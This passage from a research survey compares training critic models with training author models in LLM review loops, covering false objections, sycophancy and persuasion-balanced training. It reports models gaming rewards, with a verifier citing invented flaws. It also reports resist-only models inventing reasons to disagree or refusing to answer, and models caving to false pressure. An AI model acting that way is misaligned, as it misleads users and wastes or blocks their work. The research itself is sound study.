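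RCO's reward also encourages the critic to keep suggesting changes. Leaving a good draft untouched earns 0.5, but a change the judge prefers earns 1. This may be harmless for prose, but it could reward needless changes to a correct proof or program if the judge is biased toward them. Yu and colleagues don't report how many correct answers their critics' advice made wrong.

### Penalizing false objections directly

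Critique-RL's verdict reward treats a false objection and a missed error as equally bad, but the critic can still be unbalanced because the result also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect drafts. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a judge of programs with a reward for the verdict alone, and 85% of the programs were wrong. Rejecting every program would have earned 85% of the available reward. Training reward rose, but accuracy on held-out programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

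The full reward gives the judge most of the credit for rejecting a program only if the judge supplies a legal input that makes the program fail. This guards strongly against false objections, because no such input exists for a correct program. But it works only where a computer can check the evidence, so it doesn't carry over easily to essays or research plans.

The same researchers tested an explicit penalty for the opposite mistake, subtracting 0.5 whenever the judge accepted a wrong program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the judge wrongly rejected also rose, from 23% to 37%. A penalty for false objections would presumably make the critic miss more errors unless it also became better at judging.

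*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to penalizing needless criticism. It trains a single model to find and fix bugs, so the model acts as both critic and author. A reward based only on passing tests would not penalize the model for changing good lines. PreciseCoder adds a score for how many of the edited lines the repair needed and how many of the faults the model fixed. Zhan and colleagues then asked the models to debug 1,512 programs that were already correct.

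| Model | Untrained: changed / broke | Test reward only: changed / broke | PreciseCoder: changed / broke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4% / 19.3% | 80.7% / 17.8% | 52.0% / 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.4% / 18.7% | 69.3% / 11.4% | 48.4% / 11.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.9% / 15.5% | 73.1% / 12.6% | 54.2% / 11.1% |

Training with the test-only reward made all three models change more correct programs, and PreciseCoder reversed this even though its training data contained no correct programs. But PreciseCoder's 9B model broke about as many correct programs as the model trained on tests alone, despite changing far fewer, so the changes it learned to avoid must have been mostly harmless. Lowering the false-objection rate can likewise prevent little damage, as the arithmetic section showed.

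A critic can also be right to reject a draft but invent the reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this flaw in a reward that depended only on the score a proof verifier gave. A verifier could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the problems it listed didn't exist. The false-objection rate doesn't count these cases because the draft is wrong, but the author may waste its revision on an imaginary error.

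Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems listed by the verifier exist and justify its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. However, the rating came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so some of the increase may reflect that model's particular biases.

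*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward, then has the verifier check each proof eight times and accepts the proof only if it passes every check. That suits a system where the main concern is accepting a false proof, but it could be a poor choice for a review loop. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, and the errors were independent, requiring all eight passes would reject 34% of correct proofs.

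Other designs combine several rewards. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to review judgments about whether posts are sarcastic. It rewards the critic for scoring correct drafts high and wrong ones low, and for giving feedback that improves a frozen author's answer. For code review, *Sphinx* (2026) rewards comments that cover a checklist of real issues and penalizes overly long reviews.

OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT puts precision ahead of recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run programs. They want it to comment only when the expected savings exceed the cost of checking the comment and the expected harm of a false alarm:

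P(correct) × savings − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose a valid comment saves 10 units of work, checking any comment takes 1, and a false alarm wastes another 4. The reviewer should comment only if the probability that the comment is valid is above 36%. In a human evaluation by Trębacz and colleagues, the specially trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5 with a standard prompt. They accept that the trained reviewer misses some bugs as a result.

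They also advise against using one critic for every purpose. When training a coding model, they prefer an automatic checker that raises too many alarms to one that misses errors. They prefer the opposite for a deployed reviewer, because people stop using a tool that often wastes their time.

### Checking objections before sending them

A review system can remove some false objections without training. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EquiReview-R, a system that reviews AI research papers. For each objection in a first review, it collects the strongest evidence on both sides and states what would settle the matter. It then keeps, narrows, merges or drops the objection, or marks it as unresolved. After it has done this for every objection, it searches for problems that the first review missed.

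After training, the share of the critic's reviews with at least one major objection that was unfounded or too broad fell from 15.5% to 8.1% on 271 papers. Coverage of known problems barely changed, from 95.4% to 95.1%.

The improvement came from the revision procedure, not from training. When Zhang and colleagues removed that step, the figure went back up to 14.2%. The procedure uses about three times as many model calls as the original reviewer, but the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. Given as much computation, the original reviewer wrote longer reviews and did slightly worse, at 17.3%.

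In a separate test with matched papers, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of planted problems and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean versions. The reviewer with the matching budget found 96.7% but raised false concerns about 10.8%. In the main comparison, the models that judged which objections were valid all came from one family, so they may share blind spots. Still, anyone who trains a critic to be more careful should compare it with an untrained critic that must check its own objections.

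### Fewer false objections or better advice?

The usual argument for training critics is that it reduces false objections, but that reduction explains only part of the gains. In Critique-RL's 3B experiment, stage I raised verdict accuracy by 12.2 points but final accuracy by only 1.7. Stage II then added 2.7 points of final accuracy while improving verdicts much less. In one of Xi and colleagues' examples, the stage I critic correctly rejected a wrong solution but gave poor advice, and the author's revision failed. After stage II, the critic rejected the same solution and made a useful suggestion, and the author fixed it.

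CTRL shows a similar split. Its first stage raised the critic's average F1 score, a measure of verdict quality that combines precision and recall, from 61.2 to 68.6, but did not change final accuracy. The second stage raised final accuracy by 3.4 points, while the F1 score barely changed (69.1). Yet nearly two thirds of that gain came from less damage. Either the critic made fewer false objections but more verdict errors of other kinds, which an average score could hide, or its false objections became less harmful. Xie and colleagues don't report the false-objection rate, so their results don't show which.

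When Xi and colleagues identified the wrong drafts in advance, so that the critic only had to give advice, Critique-RL still beat the other trained critics, so its advice must have improved too. Learning to judge may improve advice, since a critic that finds the exact error can give the author specific advice. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to find the first wrong step in a solution, with no reward for the author's revision, and its critiques still helped authors correct their work.

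Xi and colleagues' test on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, gives the weakest evidence for the value of verdicts. The author, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, first answered 21.6% of the questions correctly. A critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning judged 24.4% of the drafts correctly, barely better than approving everything, but accuracy still rose to 29.8% after review. Critique-RL's verdicts were right more than twice as often (51.1%), but final accuracy was only 30.4%. Most of the gain probably came from giving the author a second attempt.

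The share of the benefit that comes from fewer false objections therefore depends on the author's accuracy. On MBPP+, where 78% of drafts were correct, CTRL's entire advantage over its untrained version came from damaging fewer correct drafts. On hard problems, better advice mattered more. Today's authors get most routine tasks right, so the MBPP+ result may be the better guide to ordinary use, although the gain there was only one point.

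### When the author ignores a good critic

Authors may ignore valid objections, as the one in the pipeline often did. Outcome rewards partly address this, because a critique that the author ignores gets no reward when the draft is wrong. Training therefore favors critiques that the author will act on. CTRL's critiques led to larger rewrites than the untrained critic's. The average similarity between draft and revision was 0.48 with the untrained critic and 0.31 with CTRL, where 1 means identical code.

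A critic that learns to persuade one author may not persuade another, as CTRL's result with GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench suggests. To stay matched to its author, the critic may need updating as the author changes, which "Training author and critic together" discusses. But some advice does transfer. Zhan and colleagues gave the written reasoning of their 9B PreciseCoder model to five stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of the stronger models' edited lines that were necessary rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points, and these models passed about as many tests as before.

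Precision alone hasn't made authors act on all of a reviewer's comments. At OpenAI, 52.7% of the trained reviewer's comments lead to a code change. The figure is 46% for changes that the company's own coding agent wrote. Some of the comments that led to no change were presumably wrong or trivial, so these figures don't show how many valid ones authors ignored.

Critique-RL's main result on MATH implies that its 7B author repaired at most about half of the drafts that drew a valid objection, assuming it left approved drafts alone. The author got 54.3% of its drafts wrong and the critic got 14.8% of its verdicts wrong, so the critic validly objected to at least 39.5% of all drafts. The net gain was 12.7 points. The repair rate reaches about half only if every mistaken verdict was a false objection that ruined a correct answer. Xi and colleagues had already trained this author to follow critiques.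 Yu and colleagues list the same gap as a limitation of RCO, which trains critics but doesn't teach authors to make better use of critiques.

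## Training the author alone

Training can change an author in three ways, and papers often blend them. It can improve first drafts, which raises base accuracy. It can help the author use valid critiques, which raises the repair rate g. It can help the author resist mistaken critiques, which means lowering the damage rate d without also lowering g.

A single figure can mix these effects. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand misleading arguments about multiple-choice safety questions. Before training, the model answered correctly and kept its answer through three misleading messages on 4.2% of the questions. After training, it did so on 76.5%. But the share of correct first answers also rose, from 72% to 89%. If that share had stayed at 72%, the final figure would have been 62%, so about 15 points of the 72-point gain came from better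 first answers.

(SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train an author to correct itself, appears in "Experiments that compare the two choices directly".)

### Persuasion-balanced training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training, which trains one model both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones.

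The training data came from two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, arguing about trivia questions for up to four turns. Each model first answered alone, because a model that saw the other's answer usually adopted it. The models then took turns persuading and responding. The persuading model wrote separate replies that appealed to logic, to emotion and to its own credibility. The responding model wrote two replies, one when told to be accepting and one when told to be resistant. Each conversation therefore branched into a tree, and a branch ended when the two models agreed.

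A program then scored every reply, giving it one point for a right answer and adding the scores of all the replies that followed from it. Even a bare "I disagree" could score well if it led to right answers. In one tree, a reply that stuck with Shirley Bassey when the other model proposed Paul McCartney scored high because two right answers followed.

Each preference pair contains two replies to the same message that give different answers, and the higher-scoring reply is preferred. The preferred reply typically keeps a right answer after a misleading message and gives up a wrong one after a helpful message. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fine-tuned models on the preferred replies and then applied DPO to the pairs. They trained a resist-only version, an accept-only version and a balanced version, for which they discarded some of the more numerous resistance pairs.

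In half of the test dialogues, the author had a right answer and received an argument for a wrong one, and in the other half it had a wrong answer and received an argument for the right one. The last column of the table gives d / (d + g), the threshold from the arithmetic section. Acting on objections helps when the critic's precision is above this threshold.

| Author and training | Kept right answer | Accepted right answer | Critic precision needed |
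| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | 53% |
| Accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 56% |
| Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 61% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 55% |
| Accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 56% |
| Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 70% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 43% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 47% |
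| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 78% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22% |

After resist-only training, all three authors needed a more precise critic than before. The two smaller models kept more right answers, but they lost so many repairs that the loss outweighed the gain. The 70B model didn't become more resistant on average. Its results varied widely across three training runs, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions.

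A test that only challenges the author can miss this failure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked the 70B models trivia questions and then replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it was wrong more than half the time even before the challenge. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

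### Why resist-only training blocks correction

In the resist-only data, the preferred reply always rejects the other model's argument. An author can fit such data by disagreeing every time, without weighing any argument. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also chose the best resist-only checkpoint by its performance on resistance examples, so their selection couldn't rule out a model that always disagrees.

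The resulting authors sometimes invented reasons to disagree. One question asked who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The resist-only author answered that nobody did. When the other model correctly named Martin Peters, the author replied that Peters's goal was really an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. The balanced author accepted the correction.

The balanced data rule out this shortcut because the author should resist a message that disagrees with it in some pairs and accept one in others, so it has to find a way to tell the two cases apart. To find out what the balanced 8B model used, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict whether the author would switch answers. The probabilities that the author assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted 96% of the decisions. How confident either side sounded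 made no significant difference.

Comparing probabilities works well for trivia, where a model can often recognize a right answer it failed to produce. It may help less on hard mathematics, where a wrong objection can seem plausible to the author, as in the 17-to-7 case. Many critiques also point to an error without offering an alternative answer to compare.

The acceptance rates in the table aren't comparable with repair rates in ordinary review loops, because every valid argument in the test contained the right answer. The author only had to adopt it, whereas Tanveer's author usually had to work it out. Balanced training restored the author's willingness to accept corrections, but this test doesn't measure skill at fixing errors.

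### Teams of a strong and a weak model

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-70B discuss trivia questions with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Without training, accuracy depended on which model went first. Both models gave independent first answers, so the model that went first was also the first to revise after seeing the other's answer. When the 70B model went first, the 8B model often talked it out of right answers, and accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when the 8B model went first.

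Balanced training of the 70B model raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. Even when the 70B model went first, accuracy ended only 2.1 points below what that model scored alone. With accept-only training, accuracy differed more depending on which model went first. The resist-only 70B model lowered the 8B model's accuracy because it disagreed with everything and sometimes wouldn't answer.

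On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions not used in training, the untrained team scored 78.5% when the 8B model went first and 73.2% when the 70B model went first. With a balanced 70B model, the 70B-first score rose to 78.5%, but the 8B-first score did not improve, at 77.7%.

### Damage and repair in later experiments

Tan and colleagues extended the approach to longer exchanges. An author answered a multiple-choice question and then received three messages in favor of a different answer, most of them with an appeal to evidence, logic, authority or emotion. The different answer was wrong if the author's first answer was right, and right if the first was wrong. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B had changed a right answer to a wrong one (damage) or a wrong answer to the right one (repair) by the end.

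| Author | Knowledge: damage | Knowledge: repair | Safety: damage | Safety: repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Told to be cautious | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

On safety questions, balanced training cut damage by 80 points with almost no loss of repairs. On knowledge questions, the balanced author still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. The difference may come from the model's knowledge, which balanced examples can teach it to use but can't expand. It answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, so it often had little basis for judging an argument. On safety questions, the safe option is probably easier to recognize.

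*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off that was harder to remove. For false criticism, a user pressured the model by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether it was sure, without giving evidence. The valid criticism was a reference note with supporting evidence. The study used DPO to train four small models to resist the pressure, accept the evidence, or do both. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Good training would make the first number in each cell negative and the second positive.

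| Test questions | Resist-only: damage / repair | Accept-only: damage / repair | Both: damage / repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

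Training on both kinds of example was clearly better for this model, but the model still did more damage on algebra than it had before training. Across all four models and four sets of questions, training on both kinds failed to reduce damage and increase repair together in seven of 16 cases.

Three of those seven cases came from Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well. Before training, it gave up 17% of its right answers on average, while the other models gave up 50% to 74%. Resist-only training made it give up more right answers on all four sets. Developers whose authors already resist most false objections, as Tanveer's did, may see the same effect.

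To look for an explanation, Ma and colleagues ranked the models' neurons on TruthfulQA twice, by their influence on yielding to pressure and by their influence on accepting evidence. Of the top 50 neurons in each ranking, 32 to 45 appeared in both, so training that suppresses one behavior could easily suppress the other. But they measured both behaviors against a conversation with no second message, so some of the overlap may come from neurons that respond to any reply.

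The trade-off may also depend on how much the author can reason before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a limit cuts replies short, caving and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change answers. When models can finish reasoning, the two behave like separate tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

The training method matters too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, after which a user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with SMART, the paper's reinforcement learning method, accepted 65% to 80% and still resisted false suggestions well.

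Some studies of resistance omit this check. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to answer the same way whether or not a user suggests a wrong answer. It measures only how often the models adopt the wrong answer and how accurate they are without a suggestion.

### Training on critiques

Other researchers train authors on critiques to make them better at the task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a strong model answer each question several times. A weaker model critiques each answer, and the strong model then revises it. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

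The strong model is then trained on its own predictions. For each answer with a surviving critique, the method computes the model's next-word probabilities with the critique in its prompt and again without it. Training moves the probabilities without the critique toward those with it. The aim is for the model to write better first drafts without a critic.

Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on a test of following precise instructions. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints but had fallen to 39.3% by the last. The science gain may be mostly noise, because Jin and colleagues tested on only 121 questions and used those same questions to pick the best checkpoint.

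The researchers tested misleading critiques only on a model without this training. They took critiques that had led the author to change a right answer to a wrong one and reused them on other drafts for the same question. With four attempts per science question, the author got at least one right 68% of the time with these critiques, compared with 75% with no critique and 77% with ordinary critiques. The filter also discards critiques that lead the author to abandon a right answer, which the author would need to practice on to learn to resist them.

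*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents that handle airline and retail customers or shop in a simulated online store. An expert model with access to the reference solution reviews every action the agent takes. When the expert finds an error, it writes a critique and a corrected action. The training example keeps the wrong action in the history and adds a fixed message marking it as wrong. The agent is then trained to produce the critique, followed by the corrected action.

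Training on both critiques and corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone by 8.4 points on average across eight combinations of model and task. The largest gain was for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B in the online store, where success rose from 24.3% to 31.6% with corrected actions alone and to 58.9% with both. Training on critiques alone beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight cases, by 5.0 points on average. Agents seem to learn more from explaining an error than from copying the right action.

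The quality of the expert's judgments mattered. When the expert lacked the reference solution and other private information about the task, its critiques produced agents with a success rate 7.5 points lower. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly found that full critiques improved a model's first answers more than feedback on only whether the previous answer was right.

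Zeng and colleagues don't measure how their agents respond to false criticism either. The finished agent works without a critic, so the tests contain no critiques. In the training data, the message saying that an action was wrong appears only after actions that the expert marked as errors, so an agent could learn that such messages are always right. A developer could easily check this by sending the same message after correct actions and counting how many the agent reverses. If it reversed many, the developer could add training examples in which the agent explains why its action was correct and keeps it.

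### Does training on feedback teach compliance?

Tayal and colleagues warn in their survey that a model trained with critiques in its input may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. They support this only with earlier research on sycophancy, which links models' deference to users partly to training on human preferences. That research didn't test models trained on critiques.

The accept-only experiments provide more direct evidence. After accept-only training, Llama-3.1-70B kept 42% of its correct answers when faced with false arguments, down from 55%, though the 8B model hardly changed. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, accept-only training improved the models' use of evidence in 13 of 16 cases, but in seven of those 13 the models also gave in to unsupported pressure more often.

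Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, found that the result depends on the training method. They placed models in a simulated quiz where other contestants gave right or wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers, with the other contestants' answers in view, raised the share of wrong answers the models corrected by about 7 percentage points but lowered the share of right answers they kept by 16. The fine-tuned models did well when a dissenting contestant offered the right answer, with one small Llama model's correction rate rising from 44% to 95%. When the dissenters offered a plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models could do worse than before training, apparently because they had learned to copy the dissenter.

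Reinforcement learning in the same setting, with a reward for a correct final answer, restored the share of right answers the author kept to within a point of its original level and preserved some of its improvement at fixing wrong ones. This suggests that learning from feedback doesn't have to make an author compliant. The risk of compliance is greatest when the training examples let the author succeed by copying or never require it to reject feedback.

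### Does resistance transfer?

Some resistance carries over to new questions and new critics. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their models on a separate set of questions where an opponent argues for false claims over several rounds. The untrained 70B model adopted 61% of the false claims, and the balanced model adopted 23%. The resist-only model looked better, at 15%, because the test contains no valid arguments that it could wrongly reject. The training arguments came from much smaller models, so the trained author had learned to resist more than one particular opponent.

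A model that writes better first drafts isn't necessarily better at resisting critics. When Song and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning without simulated contestants, accuracy rose, but it also fell further once contestants were added. Training with contestants made the models, especially the larger ones, more stable on question sets that weren't in the training data. But the contestants behaved the same way in training and testing, so this is stronger evidence of transfer to new tasks than to new critics.

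An author's response also depends on the apparent source of the critique. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, untrained models accepted the same evidence 7 to 15 points less often when the user presented it as a personal opinion. Training can widen this gap. After resist-only training, Llama-3.1-8B's repair rate on algebra fell by 18 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 53 points when it came as the user's opinion. A developer should therefore test a hardened author with critiques in the form it will receive them.

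These studies leave open the larger question of whether hardening works on real reviews of long work. They test resistance with short questions, and the criticism is usually a sentence or a paragraph arguing for another answer. None gives a trained author a false review of a long proof or program, or a false complaint about work the author did as an agent.

Success on short questions may not carry over to agents. These studies score the author's stated answer, but an agent can defend its work in words and then undo it, as the Claude models did in CAVE-Bench. Running CAVE-Bench tasks with a mix of valid and invalid complaints would show whether a trained author protects correct work and still makes the repairs users need.

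## Experiments that compare the two choices directly

The studies of trained authors and trained critics used different models, tasks and partners, so their gains aren't comparable. Three experiments trained each role in a shared setting. Training the author worked slightly better in one, training the critic worked better in another, and the result depended on the benchmark in the third. None of them tested how a trained author responds to critiques known to be false, so they compare the general benefits of training each role but don't isolate the effect of hardening the author against false critiques.

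### Each trained role with an untrained partner

In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained an author and a critic to discuss questions for five rounds. The author first answers alone, and the critic comments. In each later round, the author sees its previous answer and the critic's comment, then answers again, and only the final answer counts.

The training data come from steering these discussions. At each point, the model writes one reply naturally, one when prompted to aim for the right answer, and one when prompted to aim for a wrong answer. A program then simulates another round several times from each reply and counts how often the author ends up right. Suppose the natural reply leads to a right answer in 40% of simulations and the reply steered toward the right answer does so in 80%. If that gap exceeds a set threshold, the two replies become a preference pair,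 with the steered one preferred. If steering toward a wrong answer lowers the rate of right answers enough, the natural reply is preferred over the steered one. The method discards pairs that make little difference.

Estornell and colleagues then use DPO on these pairs to train the critic with an untrained author. Next, they train the author the same way with the trained critic. They call one pass through both roles ACC-Collab and two passes ACC-Collab+.

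The researchers tested three small models on five question sets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU (many academic subjects), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), SciQ (science) and ARC (multiple-choice reasoning). To separate the effects of training each role, they also paired the trained author with an untrained critic, and the trained critic with an untrained author. The table averages final accuracy over the five question sets. In the untrained debate, copies of the model exchange answers as peers.

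| Model | Untrained debate | Trained author only | Trained critic only | Both trained | Both, second pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Average | 71.9% | 75.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The trained author did better in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, the trained critic in 5, and they tied in 1. The published 95% confidence intervals overlap in 2 of the author's wins, which leaves 7 clear wins for the author and 5 for the critic.

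Almost all of the trained author's average lead comes from BoolQ, where it beat the trained critic by 3.0 to 6.5 points with every model. Over the other 12 combinations, the trained author averaged 72.4% and the trained critic 72.3%. On MMLU, the critic was ahead by two points on average, mainly because training Gemma as the author lowered its score to 51.9%, from 57.8% in the untrained debate.

Training both roles added only half a point to training the author alone, and it beat the better single role in nine of the 15 combinations, sometimes by 0.1 points. This is consistent with the two kinds of training preventing some of the same damage. But the comparison doesn't include a loop in which neither role is trained, and a debate among peers is a poor substitute, so it's impossible to calculate how much training each role contributed.

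The second pass mainly helped Mistral. It lowered accuracy in six of the ten combinations that used Llama or Gemma. Estornell and colleagues recommend using held-out questions to decide whether to continue training.

The order of training may also have put the author at a disadvantage in this test. The critic was both trained and tested with an untrained author, whereas the author learned with a trained critic and was then tested with an untrained one, whose comments were quite different.

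### Better drafts and a less agreeable critic

The trained author also wrote better first drafts, so its lead over the trained critic doesn't show that it resisted bad critiques better. Nearly all of that lead came from BoolQ, where Estornell and colleagues report that their trained teams were already ahead of the other methods in the first round, before any critique. The trained critic worked with an untrained author, so its gains had to come from the discussion.

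A developer who sees only the final accuracy can't tell whether the author has become better at the task or harder to mislead. In the invented loop from the arithmetic section, raising base accuracy from 60% to 65% gives a final accuracy of about 65%, and so does leaving the drafts alone and cutting the chance of damage after a false objection from 50% to 34%.

The training data could have taught either skill. In some pairs, the preferred reply keeps a right answer and the other abandons it, so the author practices resistance directly. In others, the preferred reply came from a model that had been told the right answer, so it may teach the author how to answer such questions. The test questions came from the same five sets as the training questions. Estornell and colleagues noticed that more of the author's replies were right after training, but they noticed no change in style.

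Training visibly changed the critic, but didn't make it more cautious. The untrained critic was too agreeable. In one example, the author wrongly answered that people who endured a severe initiation rated a group as less interesting. The untrained critic called this correct and added a supporting detail, while the trained critic argued for the right answer, that they rated it as more interesting. But when the author wrongly named a zygote as the answer to a biology question, the trained critic agreed and only ruled out two other options.

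This critic therefore helped by objecting more, whereas critics are usually trained to object less to correct work. More disagreement raises recall but can also raise the false-objection rate. All the published examples start from a wrong answer, so they don't show how the trained critic treated right ones. Estornell and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the reasoning in 500 discussions per team, all of which ended with the right answer, so the sample leaves out every case in which a false objection made the final answer wrong.

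The agreeable critic also made the author's test easier, because an author whose critic seldom disagrees has few false objections to resist. The author's score then depends largely on how well it answers by itself.

### Teaching an author to correct itself

The evidence for training the critic comes from an appendix to the Critique-RL paper, where Xi and colleagues compare their trained critic with two ways of training the author: ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, and SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*.

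SCoRe uses no critic. The model answers a problem, receives a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error, and answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such exchanges tends to produce a model that writes the best first answer it can and then doesn't change it. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as learning to correct errors.

SCoRe discourages that shortcut in two stages. In the first, the model earns its reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second, it earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress:

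bonus = α × (second answer's correctness − first answer's correctness)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and α is a positive weight, ideally above 1. A repair therefore earns a bonus of α, damage incurs a penalty of α, and leaving correctness unchanged brings neither.

The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It reports repairs and damage as shares of all problems.

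| Test and training | First answer right | Repaired | Damaged | Second answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 64.6% |

On MATH, SCoRe raised final accuracy by 23 points. Better first answers contributed 7.4 points, and changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones during revision contributed 14.4. Correcting more wrong answers added only 1.2. On HumanEval, first answers got slightly worse, and most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers. The main benefit of the same training method can therefore differ by task.

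The instruction is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, so after a right answer it acts as a vague false objection. The MATH result shows that an author can learn to withstand that objection, but not that the author would withstand a specific, plausible argument such as the one about coinciding circles.

Kumar and colleagues also trained the model only on single answers. Its first answers on MATH reached 61.8%, higher than with SCoRe, but its second answers fell to 59.4%. This training shrank the net loss from revision from 11.2 points to 2.4 even though the model had never practiced revising, so an author can appear hardened after ordinary training on the task.

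### A trained critic against a trained author

Xi and colleagues ran all their methods with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. The table also lists the number of outputs per problem at test time, because a review loop uses more computation than a single answer.

| What they trained | Outputs per problem | Final accuracy | Verdict accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither role by reinforcement learning, no critic | 1 | 45.74% | – |
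| Author, direct reinforcement learning | 1 | 49.78% | – |
| Author, SCoRe | At least 2 | 56.52% | 72.51% |
| Critic, supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| Critic, Critique-RL | 3 | 58.40% | 85.20% |

Critique-RL scored 8.6 points higher than direct reinforcement learning and 1.9 points higher than SCoRe. The first margin is weak evidence about which role to train, because the directly trained author had no critic and no second attempt. Even the critic with only supervised fine-tuning beat that author.

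Comparing each role with its own starting point is fairer. Training the fine-tuned author with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy without a critic by 4.0 points. Training the fine-tuned critic the same way raised the loop's accuracy by 6.6 points. That still favors training the critic, but nobody tested the directly trained author with the fine-tuned critic, so we don't know how much training the author would improve the loop.

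Xi and colleagues partly address the difference in test-time computation by sampling several answers from the directly trained author and taking the most common one. With three answers per problem, the same number of outputs as one pass through the review loop, this method was right 52.4% of the time. With 12 answers, accuracy rose to 56.8%, still below the 58.4% the loop reached in a single pass. Four passes through the loop, also 12 outputs, reached 65.9%. The trained critic therefore helped more than extra attempts alone did. But the outputs may differ in length, and Xi and colleagues did not run this test on SCoRe, the stronger competitor.

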